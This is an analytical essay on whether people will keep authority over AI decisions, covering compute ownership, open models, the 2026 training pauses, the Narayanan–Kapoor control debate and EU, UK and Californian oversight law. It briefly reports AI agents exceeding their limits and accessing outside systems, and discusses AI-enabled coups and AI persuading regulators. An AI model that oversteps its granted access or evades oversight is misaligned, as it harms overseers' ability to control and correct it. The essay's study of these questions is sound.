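The companies that train AI models don't always own the chips they use. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent most of it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Its median estimates for the five leading developers add up to the computing power of about 6.1 million H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the world total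 at around 20 million in May 2026, so these five were using roughly 30% of it, although the dates don't quite match.

Renting computers could limit a developer's power, since the owner can refuse to renew the lease, but it could also make the owner more powerful. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that the same company can supply a developer's computers, invest in it and compete with it. Google, for example, rents computing power to Anthropic and makes rival models.

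Large fixed costs help keep newcomers out. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes a cycle in which computing power leads to better models, better models attract customers, and customers' money pays for more computing power. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. A participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that consulted 272 experts, listed other ways established companies can hold back new ones, including exclusive supply deals, bundled products and patent lawsuits.

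Cost also adds to the opacity Mutter describes. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* argues that researchers without industrial-scale computing may be unable to reproduce or challenge a company's claims about its best system. A regulator could then have a legal right to inspect a model but lack the equipment to test it.

Davidson and colleagues expect the number of leading developers to fall because of rising costs, faster progress at whichever company automates its research first, and possible government centralisation. They also give reasons why it might rise, including the recent trend. The models with the highest training costs came from four groups before about 2020 and from more than twenty since. They consider the reasons for a rise weaker overall, which seems reasonable if AI does speed up its own development, but doubtful otherwise.

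### Open models as an exit

Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, so a business or university can run it without the developer's permission. If such models are nearly as good as the best closed ones, users can switch to them, and the owners of closed models have less control over users.

The best open-weight models are fairly close to the best closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that they had trailed by an average of four months since January. The difference was eight points on its index of general capability, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2025 estimate of around three months, so the gap had widened slightly. It was larger in some areas, reaching six to seven months on cyber tasks in October 2026. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, gives a range of three to seven months since DeepSeek released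 its R1 model in January 2025, and warns that such comparisons use simple test setups in which models lack the tools they were trained with.

Matching a leading model also gets cheaper over time. Davidson and colleagues cite estimates that each year the cost of training a leading model grows by a factor of 2.5, while the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls to a third. If a leading model costs $1 billion to train this year, next year's will cost about $2.5 billion, but matching this year's will cost only about $330 million.

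For ordinary decisions, a lag of four months hardly matters. A bank can score loan applications well enough with last spring's model, so no developer can force terms on it. But the refused applicant doesn't choose the model, and she has no more control over the decision when the bank downloads the software than when it rents it. Open models therefore do much more to weaken the claim that a few developers will control everything than to weaken Pisanty's claim about citizens.

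Four months could matter a great deal in the coup scenarios. Davidson gives a 40% chance that the first four months after AI research is fully automated would bring as much progress as three recent years, roughly the distance from GPT-2 to ChatGPT. If that happened, open models would in practice be years behind. However, he thinks slower progress is more likely.

The security risks of openly released AI models could end up strengthening the state. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that an open-weight model had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack. Results like this give governments a reason to restrict open models or take control of AI development.

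### Who decided on the pauses of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, AI companies paused some of their work after agents exceeded their limits and accessed outside computer systems. These pauses are some of the best evidence on who is in control, because stopping a system is the most basic form of oversight.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says the company paused part of its training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models...* (September 2026) reports that the company said it would resume once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

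In each case the company chose what to stop and for how long, and OpenAI made restarting depend on its own confidence. This supports the premise that a few organisations direct the dominant systems. The public and the businesses that rely on these models had no vote, although a pause affects both.

The pauses also count against the idea that humans have already lost control, since training stopped when executives ordered it. They show that commercial interest doesn't determine every decision either. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI gave up a public release planned for October.

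But a company can withdraw a rule it made for itself. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This resembles the mechanism Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which even a company that wants to be careful would fall behind if it were the only one. A few weeks of pauses are too short to show whether competitors would overtake a company that stopped.

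On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026) notes that the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

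It seems more likely that the US government chose to accept a promise from these companies than that it couldn't control them, because governments can tax companies, prosecute their executives, pass binding laws and refuse to buy their products. A state that leaves a decision to a company can still take it back, although this may become harder once its own army and civil service run on the company's models.

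Government power over AI companies can help prevent their owners from ruling, but a state strong enough to command every developer is also better placed to misuse AI itself. Davidson and colleagues therefore advise governments not to centralize AI development in a single project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks. They also advise governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and ensure that no one person controls enough of it to stage a coup. Competition among suppliers makes a coup harder, but it also adds to the pressure that Kulveit and colleagues expect to push people out of decisions.

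## Why do other experts expect people to keep authority?

Some experts who voted "yes" in 2022 expected companies to protect people's control out of self-interest, because companies have to please their customers.

### What customers will put up with

In an answer that Pew Research Center printed, internet pioneer Fred Baker expected people to stay in ultimate control because they make their opinions known, "if only in arrears". He thought they would replace or ignore a service that makes errors. Marketing executive Geoff Livingston expected customers to leave for a competitor after a bad experience with an automated decision. He thought companies might earn more by offering more manual control.

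An anonymous telecommunications expert pointed out that most American cars have automatic transmissions but many still let the driver change gear by hand, and took this as a sign that buyers value an override. Drivers can often switch off stability control too. But they usually can't switch off anti-lock brakes, and they no longer adjust a choke, because a computer controls the fuel. Carmakers seem to have kept the manual controls drivers ask for and dropped those few people miss.

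Sometimes customers don't ask for control. Peter Rothman, who lectures on futurology in California, pointed out that navigation apps impair people's ability to find their way, and that nobody sells a better design because users are satisfied with the current one. Peter Suber of Harvard agreed that tools that help people make decisions would make a lot of money. But like Christopher Savage, he expected some of them to steer users towards what the developer wants, and customers who don't notice this have no reason to leave.

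The market argument is much weaker when the buyer is a bank or a government agency. Suppose the imaginary lender can choose between two programs. The cheaper one wrongly refuses 50 of its 1,000 daily applicants. The better one wrongly refuses 20, but costs £4,000 a day more. Each mistake costs the lender £100 in lost profit and the applicant £1,000. The better program would save the lender £3,000 a day, less than its extra price, and would save applicants £30,000. The lender therefore buys the cheaper program, and the supplier has served its customer well even though the applicants, who are not its customers, are worse off.

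A loan applicant can at least try another lender, while someone claiming a state benefit has no competing welfare office to go to. Baker's remark about opinions could still apply to the claimant, because she can complain or vote, but both are slow and benefit claimants are a minority of voters.

Jenny Davis, a sociologist at the Australian National University, expected a different kind of pressure to preserve human authority: resistance from the public and from the high-status professionals who now make the decisions. She therefore expected doctors and judges to keep control while software took over tasks like sorting résumés. That seems plausible, but it means people would keep authority where the decision-makers are powerful, and job applicants may need a human reviewer just as much as patients do.

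Systems that have an override today may not have one in 2035. Tom Wolzein, an inventor and media executive, thought that without legislation, cost-cutting would remove the human even from systems built with a button for human intervention. Alan Inouye of the American Library Association expected designers to discourage users from intervening, because intervention makes systems less efficient. He made an exception for areas like vehicle safety, where people already expect control, regulators are active and a bad design is expensive for the manufacturer. Few of these conditions protect people claiming welfare benefits.

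### Handing over decisions on purpose

Jeremy Foote, a computational social scientist, found it hard to imagine people simply giving up their agency, according to an answer published by Pew Research Center. He argued that algorithms implement their designers' goals, and that designers choose the parameters and adjust a system until it produces what they want. On this view, people still exercise agency when they choose to delegate a decision.

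Another respondent described a family driving from Switzerland to England for a holiday. The car's navigation system chose the route and the charging stops, but the family had chosen England, and the respondent had no intention of letting AI pick the destination. People delegated in this way long before computers. Jim Spohrer, formerly of IBM, wrote that people aren't in control of important decisions today either, because they rely on organisations, experts, friends and relatives whom they trust.

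In the holiday example, the people who delegate also live with the result and can ignore the navigation, whereas at the lender the board delegates and the applicant lives with the result. Foote also accepted that systems can reach their goals by unexpected or even unintelligible routes. A board that tells its software to minimise defaults has chosen the goal but may not know that the software now refuses anyone who has recently moved house.

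People may also stop using their power to reverse a decision. Paul Jones, an emeritus professor of information science, wrote that people can override a search engine's defaults but almost never do. In a longer version of his answer, in Elon University's *Credited Responses* (2023), he added that planes and trains already drive themselves for most of a trip.

Skills fade when people don't use them. Giacomo Mazzone of the UN's disaster-risk office expected most people to become significantly less skilled, as happened with mental arithmetic after the pocket calculator. Nrupesh Soni, who runs a digital agency in Namibia, feared that the engineers who built the core of today's systems would retire and leave behind a generation used to assembling ready-made parts.

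Staffing can quickly make a choice hard to reverse. The lender needs 42 officers to decide every application by hand. Suppose it keeps five, training an officer takes six months, and each experienced officer can train two people at a time. The lender would have 15 officers after six months and could have all 42 after about a year, which would let it go back to human decisions. If it keeps none, it has to hire officers from other lenders, and there may be nobody to hire if those lenders have done the same.

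Delegation stays a real choice only if somebody pays to keep people able to make the decisions themselves. This is fairly cheap by comparison. Five officers could go on deciding 120 applications a day, without seeing the software's answers, for about an eighth of the original wage bill. But the lender gets no immediate return on that money, so it faces the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

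### What earlier technologies can show

Many "yes" voters expected society to adapt as it had before. Anthony Patt, a professor of policy at ETH Zürich, reasoned that people will find a way to keep their agency because they need it to be satisfied with their lives. Jim Fenton, a privacy and security consultant, told Pew Research Center that in 2022 people had little ability to appeal against an algorithm's decision because it came without reasons. He thought that by 2035 courts would have had enough time to decide lawsuits about these practices, and society enough time to work out where AI is appropriate.

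Some historical evidence supports this. The owners of American steamboats, mines and meatpacking plants once competed by neglecting safety, until regulation stopped them by making companies bear the cost. But these adaptations often took decades. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because owners had to redesign buildings and working practices around it. The 2022 respondents were forecasting only 13 years ahead, so this history can be grounds for optimism about the century while being weak evidence about 2035.

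Most of those earlier machines also didn't choose what to do. A closer precedent is the "Flash Crash" of 2010, a sudden fall in US share prices in which automated trading probably played a part. It led to new safeguards, including circuit breakers that halt trading. Everyone in the market could see that crash happen, but if lending software wrongly refuses people who have recently moved house, each of them sees only their own refusal, and it could be years before anyone notices the pattern.

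O'Reilly, a technology publisher, raised the related problem of scale, since AI can act at volumes and speeds that no earlier technology allowed. Suppose 2% of the lender's applicants have recently moved. An officer who is prejudiced against them and reads 24 files a day would turn away about one of them every two days. Software with the same bias that processes 1,000 files a day would turn away 20 a day. If a lawsuit takes three years, or about 750 working days, the officer would refuse around 360 of these applicants in that time and the software 15,000. Courts that adapted quickly enough to deal with the officer might be much too slow to deal with the software.

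Roger Moore, who studies speech technology at the University of Sheffield, drew the opposite lesson from the same history. He thought people had been losing control since the industrial revolution, because few of them can now mend a watch or fix a car engine. He is right that few people can make these repairs, but a driver who can't fix her engine can still go wherever she wants, so whether she has lost control depends on what she wanted to control.

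### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the most detailed case that people will keep control. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity. They use "normal" to mean that AI, though important, is a tool whose effects depend on how people and institutions use it, and that people can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

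These experts begin with the delay between an invention and its effects. Researchers develop a method, companies turn it into products, people start using the products, and organisations and laws adapt. *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides by Narayanan for the World Bank, illustrates the first three stages with large language models, an AI code editor, and individuals who create simple apps with AI. Each stage can only move so fast, so a sudden improvement in the models doesn't produce an equally sudden change in the world.

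Narayanan and Kapoor expect the process to be slowest where mistakes are serious. They had compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour in order to make decisions about them, such as criminal risk scores. Most relied on statistical methods that were decades old. One reason for caution is that complex models can fail in ways that testing doesn't reveal. Epic, a medical records company, had a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool's inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. This helped it identify cases in old records, but in a real ward the information arrived only after the doctor had spotted the illness.

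The sepsis example is good evidence that advanced AI spreads slowly in hospitals. It is weaker evidence that people keep making the decisions, because removing human reviewers doesn't require advanced AI, as the 40% loan rule shows.

Narayanan and Kapoor then separate capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. A system might be extremely good at lending and still have no power to pay out more than £5,000. People who worry about superintelligence tend to assume that very capable systems will gain power, so they concentrate on alignment, or making the systems pursue human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor instead want to stop capable systems from gaining that power.

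They think this is feasible partly because they compare AI with people who use AI, rather than with people working alone. They predicted that AI would not do much better than trained teams with simple tools at forecasting political events, or better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The second prediction may be hard to test. They discount experiments in which people give a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate anyway. Researchers also can't ethically persuade volunteers to seriously harm themselves.

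Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect a person to approve every decision. They argue that case-by-case approval destroys most of the benefit of automation, so the reviewer becomes a "rubber stamp" or the company loses to a less careful competitor. They prefer a range of other controls:

- auditors test a system before its release and at intervals afterwards
- monitors alert a person when it behaves unexpectedly
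- the system gets access only to the data and tools it needs
- it stops automatically when it crosses a safety threshold
- people can reverse its actions

As machines do more of the work, a growing share of human jobs will consist of specifying what AI should do and checking that it does it. Factory work has already shifted from manual labour towards monitoring assembly lines and handling breakdowns.

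Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to be the main reason people keep authority, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth using. Their main example is self-driving cars, where Waymo, known for caution, did better than Cruise and Uber, which had worse safety records. But crashes make the news, and Cruise lost its licence, while a lender that wrongly refuses people faces no such publicity. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies neglect safety when the harm falls on others, and they call for regulation in those cases. They also leave military AI out of their analysis and admit that one very powerful company could cause enormous damage before it suffered commercially.

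### The argument with the AI Futures Project

Narayanan and Kapoor's best-known critics are the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superintelligent. Their *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (AI Futures Project, 2025) argues that the most aggressive users determine the speed of adoption, while Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious. A hospital may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but its doctors can use ChatGPT today. The critics cite a study in which 76% of doctors used it for clinical decisions, and a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI at least several times a week.

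Narayanan and Kapoor responded to this kind of statistic in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). They wrote that most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but that this use included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. All of these figures are now old, but even the 76% is compatible with doctors keeping their authority, since a doctor who asks a chatbot what she has missed still decides on the treatment.

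The deeper disagreement is about what happens if AI improves itself. The AI Futures Project expects AI companies to automate their own research within two to ten years and reach capabilities that make the other obstacles irrelevant. Such a system could, for example, influence officials to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the main limits are outside the technology, so better technical design can't remove them. But if AI could persuade regulators to drop their objections, a better system would remove one of those outside limits. Their reply therefore depends heavily on their prediction about persuasion.

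Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote in 2025 that AI was nowhere near improving itself without people. Anthropic's later figure of 26% for research led by its model doesn't amount to that kind of self-improvement, but it makes their claim look less safe. They acknowledge in the guide that their thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself. They add that if they are wrong, they are probably completely wrong rather than slightly wrong.

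Critics also doubt that people can control AI without solving alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor say in the guide that doing so "doesn't even seem particularly hard". In *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), the blogger oliviahelens suspects that their essay is popular because people want it to be true, and calls technical progress on alignment urgent. The incidents behind the pauses of 2026 partly support the critics, since they suggest that restricting access is hard even for companies with some of the best engineers in the field. But the pauses are roughly how Narayanan and Kapoor expect control to work.

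Others wonder how much authority people would have left even if the essay is right. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says Narayanan has suggested that AI could take most decisions out of the hands of someone like Apple's Tim Cook, and asks what role human brainpower would then have. An executive who can overrule the system but hardly ever does is in control by Narayanan and Kapoor's standard, though I suspect not by most people's.

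Ethan Zuckerman noted in Prospect that the Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, yet has hired 55% more radiologists since 2016, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training them. The clinic clearly still needs radiologists, but employment figures don't settle whether they keep authority, because they don't measure how often radiologists disagree with the software or what happens when they do.

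Narayanan and Kapoor have kept to their position on policy. In May 2026, the Berkman Klein Center's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* presented their latest essay, on the downsides of extraordinary measures against new technology. They wrote that "getting our policy act together is hard, but important" for both AI and later technologies. They have also been working on a book planned for 2027.

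### More control for some, less for others

Brad Templeton, who answered "both" in 2022, was one of several respondents who expected some people to gain control and others to lose it. Mike Silber, a South African lawyer, told Pew Research Center that some people will have technology that helps them decide, others will have decisions imposed on them by governments, banks and network providers, and the rest will remain outside the system.

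Mark Perkins, who has written on transparency for the international library federation, expected software to decide whether most people get credit or a job, while wealthy people found ways around it. A wealthy applicant whom the software refuses credit can call a private banker or pay cash. Rasha Abdulla, a professor in Cairo, expected consumers to control their coffee makers and self-driving cars, but worried about surveillance equipment in the hands of authoritarian governments.

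The mixed position is probably the most accurate in the canvassing, but also the safest, since some people will almost certainly gain control and others lose it. It becomes a real forecast when someone says who will lose control, as Perkins did. A researcher could check his claim by comparing how often rich and poor applicants get a human decision.

The two camps can look further apart than they are, partly because they consider different people's control. In 2035, a lender's software might decide all 1,000 applications a day, while a supervisor opens 30 files, an auditor samples 20 more, and the board can stop the system at any time. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that people are in control. Alejandro Pisanty, who expected citizens to have very little influence, would say that the applicants are not, even if all three agreed about what happened at the lender.

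| Point in dispute | Experts who expect people to lose control | Experts who expect people to keep it | Kind of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose control matters? | The person affected by the decision | Whoever sets the system's goals and limits | Meaning |
| Is the power to monitor and stop a system enough? | No, if nobody looks at most decisions | Yes, if it prevents serious failures | Mostly meaning |
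| Can careful companies survive competition? | No, faster rivals will replace them | Yes, because poorly controlled AI makes costly mistakes | Fact |
| Will limits still hold when AI is far more capable? | No, it will find ways around them | Yes, because people can deny it power | Fact |

I'd guess that more than half of the disagreement over loans, benefits and jobs in the next decade is about what words mean. Disagreement over much more capable AI is mostly about facts. The AI Futures Project and Narayanan and Kapoor both worry about systems that nobody could stop, but after several debates with each other, they still disagree about whether such systems are coming.

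## Will the law keep a person in the decision?

Marc Rotenberg, founder and president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, told Pew Research Center in 2022 that within a decade there would be laws on AI systems that affect fundamental rights and public safety. He expected these laws to set high standards for human oversight, among other things, and said that "systems that do not meet these standards will be shut down".

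The forecast runs to the summer of 2032, so nobody can fully judge it yet. The part about legislation was less bold than it sounds, and much less bold than the part about shutting systems down. The European Commission had proposed its AI Act, including an article on human oversight, in April 2021, and EU data protection law had restricted fully automated decisions since the 1990s.

### Three things a law can demand

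Suppose a legislator wants to protect the people whom the imaginary lender's software refuses. She could write any of these into law:

- **A duty to have a reviewer.** An officer must look at each application before a refusal takes effect.
- **A right to ask for a reviewer afterwards.** An applicant who objects to a refusal can have an officer reconsider it.
- **A duty to show that review works.** The lender must prove that its reviewers find mistakes.

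A lender can meet a legal duty to have a human reviewer by employing someone who accepts every decision the software makes. A right to ask for human review helps only the people who use it. If the software wrongly refuses 50 applicants a day and four of them ask for a review, the other 46 stay refused even if the reviewer never makes a mistake.

A duty to show that review works would expose both problems. The lender might have to slip 100 files with known errors into its officers' queues and report how many they caught. This is the hardest duty to write, because somebody has to decide how many errors the officers must catch.

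### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in the EU the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Even then, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

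The word "solely" seemed to leave a loophole. A credit agency could calculate a score, a bank employee could refuse a loan because of it, and both companies could deny having made a solely automated decision. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved.

A lender had refused a loan to a woman, whom the judges call OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she believed was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden.

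The Wiesbaden court asked the CJEU whether calculating a score is already a solely automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. The CJEU held that it is, and reasoned as follows:

1. The term "decision" is broad enough to include the calculation of a credit score.
2. SCHUFA's calculation was automated, which nobody disputed.
3. The score had a significant effect, because the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse the loan in almost all cases when a score is too low.

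SCHUFA had therefore made a decision about OQ, regardless of what the lender did afterwards. The CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a company can break it even if the person affected never complains.

Who "decides" matters because the two companies hold different information. If only the lender had made a decision, OQ could not have demanded an explanation of the score from SCHUFA. She could have demanded one from the lender, but lenders generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. The CJEU wanted to close this gap.

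The judgment makes nominal oversight less useful as a defence. Suppose the imaginary lender buys its scores from an agency, and its officers refuse 98 of every 100 applicants with a low score. The score is then probably the decision, even though an officer signs each refusal. If they refuse only 60, they are evidently weighing other things too.

But the CJEU set no threshold, and the agreement rate is an imperfect measure because a careful officer who reads every payslip might also refuse 98 of the 100 if the score is accurate. The ruling can also give the applicant an awkward remedy. If the agency made the decision, she can demand human intervention there, but the person at the agency can only correct her data, not approve the loan.

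The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law authorises this kind of scoring. That court had serious doubts, because the German statute regulates the use of a score but not its calculation. An undated note by the law firm Michalsons describes the case as ongoing.

Other judges have examined what a company's reviewers do. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement in Uber's decisions to dismiss several drivers was little more than symbolic, so it applied Article 22.

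With an ordinary lender, though, Article 22 mostly gives applicants the right to ask for a human reviewer after the decision. The lender can claim that automated decisions are necessary for its contracts, refuse applicants in seconds, and offer human review to those who object. That claim is open to dispute when loan officers could read the files. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to remove this objection by letting companies use the contract exception even where a human could have decided. The proposal, part of a package on data and cybersecurity, is not yet law, and the law firm Freshfields reports that agreement is expected in the first half of 2027.

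### What the AI Act asks of an overseer

The AI Act puts its human oversight duties on "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring, education, credit, insurance and law enforcement. The provider has to design such a system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the design must enable the overseer, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

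- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system safely to a halt with a "stop" button or something similar

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to choose human overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also suspend a system if they have reason to think it presents a risk, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell people when the system makes or helps make decisions about them.

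These requirements are considerably stricter than having someone sign. An officer who has to call the manager before overruling the software arguably lacks authority, and one with 30 seconds per file can hardly interpret the software's output. But Article 14 requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context, and doesn't generally require a person to examine each decision. The AI Act can therefore allow minimal oversight of individual decisions. For example, a lender whose supervisor opens 30 files in 1,000 could comply, provided he understands the software and can stop it.

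The rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, is much stricter. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it. However, EU or national law can waive the second check as disproportionate in police, border and asylum work, where a false match can do serious harm.

The GDPR still applies alongside the AI Act. For the 970 applications that the supervisor never opens, the lender would probably need an exception under Article 22 of the GDPR and would have to offer refused applicants a human review. The AI Act gives them less. Its Article 86 (RGPD's online copy) entitles an affected person to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but it doesn't oblige anyone to reconsider.

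The AI Act comes closer than the GDPR to requiring evidence that human review works, but it does not go that far. Providers must show that people *can* oversee the system effectively, but Article 14 does not specify how many errors overseers should catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says it is challenging to define when oversight is effective, or when an overseer understands a system well enough, and expects compliance tests to be complex.

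The requirement about automation bias illustrates the difficulty, since an officer could pass a written test on the bias and still accept every proposal the same day. Providers of credit and hiring software also assess their own compliance. Among stand-alone high-risk systems, outside bodies currently assess only biometric ones.

### Postponed to 2027 and 2028

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The duties for stand-alone systems, such as credit-scoring and hiring software, were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

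Legislators delayed the deadlines because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities responsible. *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, notes that companies would otherwise have had to demonstrate compliance without finished benchmarks. That is a fair reason for a delay, especially for a requirement as vague as effective oversight. But the new dates don't depend on the standards being ready, so if the standards are late again, companies will face the same problem in December 2027 and can use the same argument for another postponement.

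The exemption for older systems may matter more than the delay. If a supplier lawfully puts one unit of a type and model on the market before the deadline, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A lender could therefore buy a program in 2031 that was first sold in 2027, and still be using it in 2035 without Article 14 applying.

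How many systems stay exempt will depend on what counts as a significant change. A supplier that redesigns its software every year will soon lose the exemption, but systems that use the decades-old statistical methods Narayanan and Kapoor found behind many decisions about people could keep it for a long time. A fixed rule like the 40% limit on loan repayments probably isn't AI under the Act, although the GDPR still covers it.

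Providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed. This gives people claiming state benefits a firm date that people applying for loans may not have.

The Digital Omnibus also weakened a general duty to train staff. Companies previously had to ensure that employees who work with AI understood it sufficiently, but now they have to take measures to support that understanding. The separate requirement for competent, trained overseers remains, but it takes effect only when the other high-risk duties do.

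### Looser limits in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since relaxed it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which have applied since February 2026. They remove the general prohibition, so a company can let software make significant decisions alone on almost any lawful basis, including its own legitimate interests. The stricter limits now apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about a person's health, ethnicity or religion.

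In return, the organisation must provide the safeguards described earlier, including a human review if the person asks for one. A minister can issue regulations on what counts as "meaningful human involvement", so a government could narrow or widen the protection without passing another Act.

This makes little difference to most loan applicants, because a lender in the EU would rely on the contract exception and have to offer them much the same review. Job applicants lose more, because a UK employer that lets software reject candidates doesn't have to argue, as an EU employer does, that this is necessary for entering into a contract. That argument is hard to make if recruiters could have read the applications. The SCHUFA judgment also doesn't bind UK courts, since it came after Brexit.

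### California's choice between an opt-out and an appeal

California's rules on automated decision-making technology took effect in January 2026. As adopted, they give businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions until 1 January 2027 to comply. Significant decisions include those about lending, housing, education, employment and health care.

A business has to notify people before it uses the technology on them and explain its use if they ask. It must also let them opt out, unless it offers an appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. Employers that use software to hire people, assign work or set pay don't have to offer an opt-out or an appeal if the software works for its purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate.

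California's rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so a business with a qualified reviewer on every decision is outside them. The rules don't require companies to have a reviewer, but they give them a reason to appoint one. Those reviewers might examine decisions carefully or just click "accept", depending on how closely the state's privacy agency checks.

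Although lending is on the list, refused loan applicants often won't have a right to a human review. California's privacy statute exempts data covered by federal financial privacy law, which governs most of the data that banks collect from loan applicants. A refused applicant can still demand the lender's reasons under federal credit law.

Several other states have focused on the use of AI in their own agencies. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, lists Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana among those building rules that include inventories, impact assessments and human review. Spatola warns that policymakers may "confuse human presence with human judgment", and wants agencies to test whether officials can still detect failures after using a system repeatedly. Requiring such tests would come close to requiring agencies to show that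 human review works.

### What each law creates

| Law | Must a person review each decision first? | Can the person affected ask for a review? | Must anyone show that review works? | Status in October 2026 | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes for significant decisions, unless an exception applies | Yes, where an exception applies | Only through a general duty to demonstrate compliance | In force since 2018 | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
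| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | No, except for biometric matches, but someone must oversee the system | No, she can only get an explanation | Partly. The provider must show that people can oversee the system. | Starts December 2027 or August 2028 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | No, apart from some decisions that use sensitive data | Yes | Only through a general duty to demonstrate compliance | In force since February 2026 | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
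| California's rules | No | Yes, if the business offers an appeal instead of an opt-out | No | In force, with a deadline of 1 January 2027 for existing users | About $2,700 per violation, or $8,000 if intentional |

For large companies, the European and UK maximums are whichever figure is higher. California's fines are much smaller, but they can add up. If a company denied an appeal to 10,000 people and each denial counted as a violation, it could owe about $27 million. Individuals can't sue under these rules, so only the privacy agency and the state's attorney general can bring such a case.

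The most common protection is a right to ask for a human reviewer after the decision. No law in the table requires an organisation to measure how many mistakes its reviewers catch, which is a serious omission because required reviewers often fail. The GDPR's general duty to demonstrate compliance does let a regulator ask for evidence that a human is really involved. It could, for example, demand records of how long officers spend on each file and how often they overrule the software.

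### Rotenberg's forecast so far

Rotenberg was right about legislation in the EU, which enacted a law with demanding standards for human oversight well before his deadline of summer 2032. The law's stand-alone duties are due to start more than four years before that deadline, so they would still start in time if they were postponed again by two years.

His forecast looks much weaker outside the EU. The UK has made solely automated decisions easier, California lets businesses choose among several safeguards, and the White House accord with technology companies is voluntary. If he meant that high standards would become normal around the world, the trend since 2022 doesn't support the forecast.

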